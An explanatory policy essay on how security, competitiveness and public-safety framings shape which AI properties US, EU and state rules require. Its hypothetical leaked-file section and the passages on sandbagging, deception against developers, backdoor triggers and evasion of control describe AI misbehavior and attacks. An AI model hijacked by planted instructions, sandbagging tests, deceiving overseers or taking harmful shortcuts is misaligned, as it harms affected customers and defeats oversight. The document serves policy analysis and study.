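# How national-security framing changes which safety properties AI standards put first

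## What is a national-security framing, and which safety properties are at stake?

A national-security framing justifies a rule or test as protection against hostile states, groups or criminals. Governments use this framing for artificial intelligence (AI), but they also argue that the technology can hurt people and that a country should stay ahead of its industrial rivals. The reason they choose influences which features of an AI system officials examine. For example, an agency worried about foreign spies has reason to check whether someone could steal a model, while an agency worried about accidents has reason to check whether the model does its job.

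When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) called the change a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". A narrow approach might leave out bias in automated decisions, according to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*. It could also neglect alignment, the degree to which a system pursues the goals its designers or users intend, even when nobody is attacking or watching it. Tests that look only for attacks would miss failures that happen without one. Whether governments have narrowed their focus in this way is an empirical question, and examining it requires some defined terms.

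### Standards, evaluations and voluntary frameworks

A standard is a written specification that sets terms, requirements or methods so that different organizations build and check things in the same way. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many standards. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical guidance for government and industry. Armed forces also have their own standards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) cites MIL-STD-882, the American military's approach to eliminating hazards where possible and minimizing the rest.

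Most standards are not binding until a law, a contract or a large customer requires them, as European law does. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps which terms occur close together in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. In the European Union's texts, "high risk" is linked to the most other terms. "Conformity assessment" ranks first on a separate measure of influence, which gives more weight to links with well-connected terms. "Quality management" and "notified body", the outside organization that checks a product against the rules, are tied just behind it.

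An evaluation is a test of a particular system. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define evaluations as systematic assessments of performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after release. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding paper of 2023, listed four subjects for such tests:

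- abilities that would help a malicious user
- harms to society, such as biased output
- the strength of safeguards and cybersecurity
- abilities and tendencies that might lead to loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system

The institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe, and took no responsibility for release decisions. An evaluation can therefore measure a property that no rule requires. Standards can also include requirements that nobody yet knows how to measure.

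A voluntary framework recommends practices without a legal penalty for ignoring them. One example is NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that NIST's framework treats safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. AI companies also write frameworks for themselves, typically as if-then commitments, in which the company adds certain protections if a model crosses some threshold of ability.

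In June 2026, a White House order provided for a voluntary government preview of powerful models before release, with a classified threshold for which models are covered. Even a voluntary request can be hard to refuse when it comes from the state. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, contrasts this arrangement with the European Union's AI Office, whose power to request access and run evaluations is based on published law.

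### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

In political science, securitization is the process by which a community comes to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, set out the full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

*Securitization Theory*, by Baele and Thomson, describes securitization as a sequence. First, a speaker of some standing, who may be a political leader, an agency, a lobbyist or a pressure group, declares that a threat endangers the survival of something the audience values. The threat could be a virus or a foreign technology, and what it endangers could be the state or its citizens. The audience then accepts or rejects both the description of the threat and the remedy. If it accepts them, the speaker gains license to act outside the normal bounds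 of politics, with less debate and fewer people involved in decisions.

The theory borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin the observation that some sentences perform actions instead of describing them. Saying "I do" at a wedding, for example, makes a marriage. In Wæver's account, an official who says the word "security" likewise claims a special right to act. A real danger, such as a deadly virus, can also be securitized. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver that requires more than a declaration: the speech act must succeed in giving a political community a shared understanding of the threat. Speakers without authority may fail to create that understanding, and some governments don't try to. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Emmanuel Macron declared France "at war", while Sweden continued to speak of individual responsibility.

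Research on disease suggests how a framing might change the content of policy as well as its tone. Baele and Thomson report Stefan Elbe's argument that security language brought HIV/AIDS more attention and money, but also shifted the response away from civil society and toward military and intelligence organizations. Something similar could happen with AI. A framing that changes who tests AI systems would also change the questions testers ask, because people carry over the habits of their profession.

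According to RUSI's commentary, AI is already being securitized. The commentary's clearest example is a letter of June 12, 2026, in which US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The grounds were national security and a disagreement over a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. Anthropic suspended the models for every customer.

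That was an exceptional measure on any ordinary reading. The audience is harder to identify, since the measure came in a letter to one company. The case fits later versions of the theory better than the original, because they allow security practices to make something a security issue without a speech that persuades the public.

Official language about AI is also more varied than the Copenhagen sequence suggests. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded twenty-five American texts from government, technical organizations and the press. They separated threat language, which names an enemy and calls for exceptional measures, from risk language, which looks for underlying causes of harm and calls for precaution within normal regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" accounted for 20.32% of the codings and "militarization"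 for 1.60%. In the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, the figures were 3.34% and 10.67%, and the text referred to China 696 times. The difference may reflect the commission's national-security mandate more than any change of mind in Washington. These percentages also don't measure what either text requires anyone to do.

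Their more useful observation concerns what speakers want to protect, and from what. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It presents AI as a danger to humanity, which is security language of the strongest kind, yet it names no foreign enemy. Securitization alone, then, does not push alignment aside. The effect depends largely on which threat the speaker picks, and an official could just as well name loss of control as a threat to the nation and order tests for it.

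### Security, competitiveness and public safety

A national-security framing justifies a rule as protection against a hostile actor. A public-safety framing justifies a rule as protection against harm to people from any source, whether a criminal or a defective product. A competitiveness framing justifies a rule, or the absence of one, by its effect on a country's lead over rivals in industry and technology.

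All three can support the same measure. One example is weight security, which means protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that constitute it) from theft. One official may defend it because a rival army could run the stolen model, another because a rival industry would save the cost of building its own, and a third because a thief could remove the protections against misuse. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use this example to argue that a measure against one adversary can benefit everyone, since weights that China cannot copy are also harder for violent groups to obtain.

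The framings lead to different judgments about measures that take time. Someone concerned with public safety would see three extra months of testing as prudent, while someone concerned with market share would see them as helping competitors. An official concerned with national security could support or oppose the extra testing, depending on whether the untested model or the rival's model seems more dangerous.

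Real documents mix the three. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, explained the renaming of the institute in a written statement to Parliament. Within a few lines, he moved from AI-driven growth to national security and then to protecting citizens from crime. Amazon, replying in 2025 to the US government's request for comments on its AI Action Plan, wrote of "our economic and national security interests" and recommended open markets as the way to serve both.

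*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects such replies from AI companies. It argues that merging AI leadership with national security creates a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because every policy choice becomes a question of national survival. The replies show that companies have adopted this language, but not that it persuaded officials. Merging the two also makes the effect of a security framing hard to isolate. If a document that mixes all three reasons neglects alignment, the cause may be the wish to win a race rather than the fear of attackers.

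### The properties in question

A safety property is a feature of an AI system that a standard can require or a test can measure. Eight properties, or families of properties, cover most of what governments ask for.

| Property | What has to hold | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | The system refuses dangerous requests, and filters and account checks catch others | Malicious users, jailbreaks |
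| Robustness against attackers | The system keeps performing properly under hostile inputs | Attacks through the data it reads |
| Weight security | Nobody steals the model's weights | Hackers, spies, disloyal employees |
| Provenance and freedom from foreign influence | The buyer knows who made the system and from what, and no foreign power shaped its behavior | Poisoned training data, hidden code, a compromised supplier |
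| Assured access for the state | The government can inspect or use the system when it needs to | A company's refusal, restrictive terms, withdrawal of service |
| Reliability | The system does its intended job consistently under the conditions its makers designed it for | Errors, invented facts |
| Alignment and human control | The system pursues the intended goals, and people can correct or stop it | Badly specified goals, wrong lessons from training |
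| Fairness, privacy and other rights | The system does not discriminate unjustly or expose personal data | Biased data, surveillance, leaks |

Some of these are only loosely properties of a model. Weight security depends largely on the developer's computers and staff, and assured access depends on a contract or a law. The comparison includes them because governments demand them of AI alongside the other properties.

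"Robustness" needs the qualifier "adversarial" when it refers only to attacks, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word alone to mean behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, of which an attack is only one. A driving system that copes with snow is robust in that broader sense but may still fail when someone tampers with a road sign.

### One leaked file, four causes

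An AI agent is a system that uses tools and takes actions with little human oversight. Suppose a company gives one access to its email and customer database, and the agent emails the whole customer file to an outside address. The log shows a single outgoing message, which could have come about in at least four ways.

Perhaps an attacker hid an instruction in a message to the company, and the agent obeyed it while sorting the mail. Security researchers call this agent hijacking, and the property that failed is robustness against attackers. Testers can plant such instructions in emails and web pages and count how often the agent complies, but a low count is limited evidence of robustness. Qi and colleagues explain that an attacker may be able to trigger every time a failure that would happen by accident once in a million times. Testers therefore have to look for the worst case, whereas a study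 of accidents could use averages.

Perhaps, instead, an employee leaving for a competitor asked for the file, and the agent sent it. In that case, the system lacked adequate safeguards against misuse. Testers can check for these by making improper requests, first plainly and then with jailbreaks, to see whether the agent refuses and whether account permissions stop the transfer. The case also shows that "aligned" is ambiguous, because the agent did what its user intended, against the wishes of the employer and the customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says alignment can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, so calling a system "aligned" means little without specifying whose intentions it follows.

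A foreign supplier could also have planted the behavior by training the model to send out customer records whenever a certain phrase appears. That is tampering, and the property at issue is provenance. Ordinary behavioral tests are poor at detecting it because testers would have to happen to use the phrase. Buyers need records of who trained the model and on what data, along with technical searches for hidden triggers. A domestic supplier could do the same harm to customers, but the supplier's nationality may well determine which government agency takes an interest.

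In the last version, nobody meant any harm. A manager told the agent to settle a billing dispute by noon, and the agent decided that the quickest way was to send the contractor the entire file. Testers look for this kind of failure, called misalignment, by giving the agent legitimate tasks that have a harmful shortcut and varying the signs that someone is watching. The results need careful interpretation because a system may behave differently when tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one form of this, "sandbagging", in which a system performs below its abilities on an evaluation, potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions.

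If the agent simply confused two addresses, that would be a reliability failure. In every version, the customers lose their privacy, and it would help to have a filter that keeps customer records from leaving the company or a rule that a person must approve each message to an outside address. These controls are especially useful because they work even when nobody knows the cause. However, they cover only the routes that someone thought to block, and an agent that takes harmful shortcuts may find another. An agency that tested this agent only for hijacking could give it an excellent score without learning anything about its conduct in the billing dispute.

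### Why "safety" and "security" are hard to separate

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent, with safety dealing with unintended harm and security with deliberate attack. In their example, a noisy line and a forger may do damage to a message that looks the same, but guarding against them takes different tools. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals whether noise has garbled the text. It is useless against a forger, who can alter the message and recompute the number. Stopping the forger takes a code that depends on a secret key.

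Qi and colleagues define safety as protecting the world from the system, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. In 2023, the UK government defined AI safety more broadly, to cover both deliberate and accidental harms from AI, and used "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from attack.

These definitions classify the same events differently. The employee who took the customer file acted deliberately, so the case leans toward security by the test of intent. The harm fell on the customers, who are outside the system, so it is a safety matter by the test of direction unless the employee first attacked the system with a jailbreak. Under the British definition, it is a safety matter with or without a jailbreak.

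A security breach can also cause an accident, and a safety flaw can make an attack possible. Lin and colleagues give the example of a hijacked car that crashes. They also describe a model that relies too readily on whatever it reads, which is a flaw in its objectives that attackers can exploit.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that alignment cannot stand in for safety in the engineering sense, because it concerns a system's intent and not the hazards of a given use. Safety engineers, following ISO/IEC Guide 51, define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and tie it to a specific use, often with a numerical limit. At the strictest of the four safety integrity levels, for example, a protective function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands.

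They also contend that talk of an arms race with China has lowered the thresholds for both safety and security. If so, alignment and robustness may both be sacrificed for speed, in addition to any trade-off between them. Their insistence on a defined use is persuasive for a targeting system but harder to apply to a general-purpose office agent, whose users keep finding new tasks for it.

Countries also use the word "safety" differently, which adds to the confusion. Guo and Zhang found that the terms most closely associated with "safety" were "health" and "security" in European texts, and "robustness" and "reliability" in American texts. In Chinese texts, where the single word *anquan* covers both safety and security, the closest term was "stability". Guo and Zhang counted words that occur within fifteen words of each other. They pooled three years of documents, so their results cannot show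 whether any government's usage changed over time.

Security specialists consider threats from AI systems themselves as well as from outside attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than twenty industry leaders, officials and experts on what mattered most. In the resulting ranking, a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first, and hardware protection for model weights and other components came fourth and eighth. But rules on what AI agents may do came third, and provable mechanisms against "dangerous or unaligned AI actions" came ninth. A separate ranking by cost-effectiveness included the study of AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on. Several authors disclose a conflict of interest, because they work for firms that sell related services.

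Even so, the rankings show that a program with "security" in its title can cover the case of the agent that leaked the customer file on its own reasoning. The name of an institute or an order is weak evidence of what it covers, and the properties it requires and the tests it runs are better evidence.

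## What do documents written for public safety ask for?

Between 2023 and 2026, President Biden, three American states and the European Union each adopted AI rules mainly to protect people from harm. Governments at a summit in Britain also signed a declaration with the same purpose. These texts are the baseline for judging what a security framing changes. If that framing pushes alignment aside, alignment should be more prominent here than in texts written for national security. Some of these texts do give alignment serious attention. Others deal mostly with discrimination, privacy and transparency, and nearly all include measures against spies, hackers or weapon makers.

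### Executive Order 14110 and the Bletchley Declaration

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development and use of AI. The order set eight principles for federal agencies. One was that AI must be safe and secure. The others dealt with innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Later sections gave agencies specific tasks on discrimination and privacy.

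The duties for AI companies had a different legal basis. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that gives the president powers over private industry for the sake of national defense. Under that act, the Commerce Department was to make developers of the most powerful models report three kinds of information to the government:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process against "sophisticated threats"
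- who held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response

Until the department set its own thresholds, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

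The order required NIST to write guidance for the red-team tests. In the meantime, companies had to report any results they already had on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing "real or virtual events", and on the "possibility for self-replication or propagation". The stated legal purpose of the company reports was to ensure the "continuous availability" of reliable AI, including for national defense. The order also required the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats, and it called for rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. So an order presented as protection for workers, consumers and minorities already contained much of what a security agency would want.

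Alignment is much harder to find in the order. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, and gave three examples of such risks. Two were help with weapons and powerful cyberattacks, and the third was "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". That describes loss of control, but it is part of a definition that determines which models the rules cover. The list of interim test results included self-replication but not evasion. A model that can copy itself to other computers would be harder to shut down, but testing for this ability doesn't show whether the model would use it without being asked.

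The order's section on safety and security never uses the word "alignment", and no company had to show that its model pursued the intended goals. The order comes closest in a remark, under its principle of safety, that testing will help ensure that AI systems "function as intended". Companies only had to report what their tests found, not pass them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an "apparent shift in focus" from AI safety under Biden's order to AI security, and gives "encoding alignment with human values" as its example of safety. Biden's order and its successors do differ in stated purpose, but the example is a poor one because the order did not require any such encoding. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Anyone who takes it for an alignment program will overestimate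 how far the US government later moved away from alignment.

Two days after Biden signed the order, 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. The signatories included the United States and China, as James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*. The Declaration, as reproduced in Werd I/O's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, says that developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. It asks them to test their systems and be open about their plans, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". It also connects issues of control to alignment with human intent, and raises more familiar concerns about bias and privacy. The Declaration was clearer about alignment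 than Biden's order, but it was not binding and did not specify a test.

### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. The Act's longest list of duties applies to "high-risk" systems, which it defines largely by how they are used. Examples include analyzing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025).

A company that supplies such a system must manage the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must examine its training data for bias and record where the data came from. It must keep documentation and logs, which authorities can demand to see. It must design the system so that a person can oversee, override and stop it. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against poisoned training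 data and inputs designed to fool the model. European standards bodies have the job of turning these duties into technical specifications.

These duties cover a lot for a hiring tool. Suppose a company trains one on its past hiring decisions, and the tool learns to prefer applicants who resemble the company's current employees. In a loose sense, it has learned the wrong goal. The Act doesn't use that language, but its checks for bias and accuracy might well catch the problem. The high-risk rules therefore cover some misalignment, as long as it shows up as an error or unequal treatment.

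The high-risk rules don't require anyone to test whether a system behaves differently when it is unobserved, or whether it takes harmful shortcuts toward a legitimate goal. Human oversight would help only if the overseer noticed the behavior. Omitting these tests may be reasonable for a loan-scoring program, which can do little besides produce a number, but it is less reasonable for an agent with access to email and a customer database. The rules explicitly require robustness against attackers and leave out alignment, even though they are justified as protection for citizens and not as defense against a foreign enemy.

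### Europe's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and serve as the basis for other products. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Their developers must evaluate them, including with adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents, protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack, and document how they built it. According to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, these obligations began on August 2, 2025, and applied in full a year later.

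The Act itself contains little about alignment. Under an annex, these companies must describe model adaptations, including alignment, in their technical documentation where applicable, but they don't have to show that the alignment work succeeded. One recital mentions unintended problems of control related to alignment with human intent, in nearly the same words as the Bletchley Declaration. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, guide interpretation but impose no duties.

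The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, applies the idea. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter call it a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that doesn't sign the Code must still meet the Act's obligations some other way.

Companies that sign must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University:

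- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive cyber abilities
- harmful manipulation

Under these documents, developers have to analyze each risk, decide whether it is acceptable, and add protections until it is. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art", and treats model evaluations as integral to a model's whole life.

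The Code also has signatories consider a model's "propensities" (what it tends to do) as well as what it can do. Its list of propensities includes misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias and a lack of reliability. No other text in this group comes as close to making alignment a required subject of assessment. If a model had the skill to escape control, the company would have to assess how likely the model was to use it, and showing that a model lacks the skill would not be enough to satisfy this part of the Code.

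The chapter lets the company decide what level of risk is acceptable, although the EU's AI Office can challenge its judgment. The chapter also applies only to the makers of models, so a business that builds an office agent on someone else's model has no duties under it.

Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* recounts that early drafts also named the infringement of fundamental rights as a risk, and that the drafters "seesawed" before settling on the final four. Rights remain in a broader list of harms that companies should consider, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains, but they are no longer among the risks that companies must address every time. In this case, attention to security threats and attention to misalignment grew together, since the final list includes loss of control alongside weapons and hacking but leaves out rights, a classic public-protection concern.

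### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify the Union's digital laws. Arguments about competitiveness had already built support for a delay. That September, Mario Draghi, the former central banker whose 2024 report warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, had called for a pause in this stage of the Act. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the resulting law as aiming to reduce the regulatory burden and deal with "acknowledged implementation challenges".

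Those challenges were real. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was meant to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. Someone with no interest in the AI race could have supported the delay for that reason alone, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to competitiveness.

The result was *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, 2026. It delays the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products (Leaseurope, 2026). It also removes machinery from the full high-risk regime. An analysis of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* notes that the Commission must reintroduce equivalent requirements through the separate machinery law, also with a target date of August 2028. Smaller companies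 get simpler documentation duties.

The omnibus also added some protections. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who haven't consented. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that companies now have a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, and that the AI Office has a larger role in enforcement. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns businesses not to treat the law as "a broad pause on AI regulation in Europe".

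The delay, made for the sake of competitiveness, affected fairness, reliability, human oversight and robustness against attackers together, because they belong to the same set of duties. It did not postpone the duties for models with systemic risk, which cover loss of control, and it left the Code's treatment of misalignment intact. This counts against any theory in which economic pressure always removes alignment first. A likely explanation is that only a handful of companies train models of that size, while the high-risk rules affect employers, banks and schools across Europe, along with their suppliers.

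### Three American state laws

The rescission of Biden's order left the United States without a general federal safety rule for frontier models, and three states wrote their own. California was the first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and later amended it. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, he complained that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Springfield Business Journal reported.

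AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share most of their wording. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They differ mainly in their deadlines, penalties and audits.

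| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
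| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required |

Each law centers on "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

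The law's requirements cover loss of control. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight. They must also describe how they protect unreleased model weights from thieves and insiders. The law doesn't prescribe a particular test or passing score for either loss of control or weight security.

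The incident rules go further and require developers to report a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine controls or monitoring. This describes misalignment without using the term, and no attacker needs to be involved. The duty applies only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Loss of control on its own counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

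These conditions exclude almost everything that goes wrong in ordinary use. When the agent emailed a customer file to a contractor to settle a billing dispute, nobody died, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent didn't deceive its developer. The developer would therefore not have to report the leak to the state, even if a hijacker had caused it. The laws address misalignment only as a possible disaster, and they contain no duties on hostile inputs, discrimination or personal data.

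New York's law was originally broader. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" among the events that could count as a safety incident. The first version also prohibited deployments that posed risks of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Neither provision is in the amended text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment as a move toward California's approach and says it also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million. The legislature kept its language about protecting the public, so a duty that bore directly on alignment shrank without any switch to a security framing.

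Enforcement depends heavily on the frameworks that companies write for themselves. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, and a vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires outside audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors may not have a financial interest in the developer, and their pay can't depend on the result. They must check whether the company did what the law and its framework require, but they don't have to test the model's behavior.

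New York and Illinois also make large developers disclose their principal owners, though none of the three states requires them to disclose where a model's training data came from. All three let developers leave details out of what they publish to protect national security, and they don't count "lawful activity of the federal government" as a catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. These laws therefore barely cover how governments use AI against their enemies.

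### Which properties each text covers

In the table below, "required" means that a provision obliges someone to secure, assess or report on a property, even if only in extreme cases. "Mentioned" means that the property appears only in a principle, definition, recital or nonbinding statement. Alignment and human control have separate rows because a law can require a stop button without addressing the system's goals. For provenance, "required" refers to records of training data or protection of the training process, since none of these texts requires companies to test a model for foreign influence.

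| Property | Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | Bletchley Declaration | AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | AI Act and Code, models with systemic risk | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | Required | Mentioned | Required | Required | Required |
| Robustness against attackers | Required | Absent | Required | Required | Absent |
| Weight security | Required | Absent | Absent | Required | Required |
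| Provenance and freedom from foreign influence | Required | Absent | Required | Required | Absent |
| Assured access for the state | Mentioned | Absent | Required | Required | Absent |
| Reliability | Mentioned | Absent | Required | Required | Absent |
| Alignment | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Required | Required |
| Human control | Required | Mentioned | Required | Required | Required |
| Fairness, privacy and other rights | Required | Mentioned | Required | Required | Absent |

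## What do American orders written for security and competitiveness ask for?

Between October 2024 and June 2026, two American presidents issued four major texts that treat AI mainly as a matter of national security, competition with rival countries, or both. Some of these texts omit alignment, as would be expected if a security framing pushes it aside. But the earliest, which appeals to national security as openly as the others, called for tests of how well models can act on their own, while the latest calls only for tests of hacking ability.

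### National Security Memorandum 25

President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) on October 24, 2024. In it, he warned that the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if the government was slow to use AI. According to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, a senior official called the memorandum a "formal charter" for the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing office within NIST.

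The institute became the companies' main point of contact for voluntary tests before and after release. Its tests were to cover "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy" and other risks, while the Energy Department dealt with nuclear ones. Where appropriate, they were also to cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. Within 180 days, the institute was to seek early tests of at least two frontier models, to find out whether they could:

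- help with offensive cyber operations
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carry out malicious behavior autonomously
- automate the building of other models with such abilities

The last two abilities are relevant to loss of control because a model that can attack without supervision, or build other models that can, would be hard to stop if it did so unprompted. But these tests, like the reports on self-replication under Biden's 2023 order, show what a model can do, not what it tends to do. The memorandum didn't require the kind of test that would catch the office agent in the billing dispute.

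Its research plans came closer to addressing alignment. Eight departments and agencies were to prioritize research on AI safety, as well as on security, robustness and reliability. The safety research might include interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to explain its behavior.

Much of the rest is typical of a security document. Intelligence officials were to list the ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. The committee that screens foreign investment was to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to "critical technical artifacts", a category that includes model weights. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, was to develop classified tests of how far a model could speed up cyberattacks. Biden's policy therefore included classified hacking tests run by an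 intelligence agency before Trump's did. Under Biden, these tests accompanied a broader, unclassified program at a civilian agency.

Biden acknowledged in the memorandum that harm "could occur even without malicious intent". His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a practical reason for combining safety with speed. In remarks that CSIS quotes, he said that officials who doubt a system is safe and reliable will be slow to adopt it, because "uncertainty breeds caution". By this argument, a security agency has its own reason to care about accidents. It is a fairly weak basis for alignment, though, because it gives officials who already trust an untested system no reason to test it.

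### Executive Order 14179 and the AI Action Plan

On January 23, 2025, three days after rescinding Biden's 2023 order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179. Its stated policy was to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

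The order sets no test for AI systems and no duty for their developers. The only quality it asks for in a system is freedom from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It gives competitiveness more prominence than security as a reason, and it asks for none of the technical safety properties, including robustness against attackers, weight security and alignment.

The White House published the resulting plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025, under the slogan "Winning the Race". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes the plan and a later cyber strategy as treating AI as a security capability, an economic asset, an infrastructure issue and a geopolitical contest. The plan recommends a long list of actions for agencies, and it covers how AI systems behave much more extensively than the order that commissioned it does.

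According to one passage, developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, and this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. The recommended remedy is a research program on interpretability, control systems and adversarial robustness. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead it with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly Biden's AI Safety Institute.

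Sullivan had made nearly the same argument nine months earlier. Two administrations that agreed on little else about AI concluded that armed forces need systems whose behavior they can predict. Interpretability research could help reveal that a model pursues the wrong goals, but it also helps with ordinary errors. The passage contains no instruction to check an existing model's goals before release.

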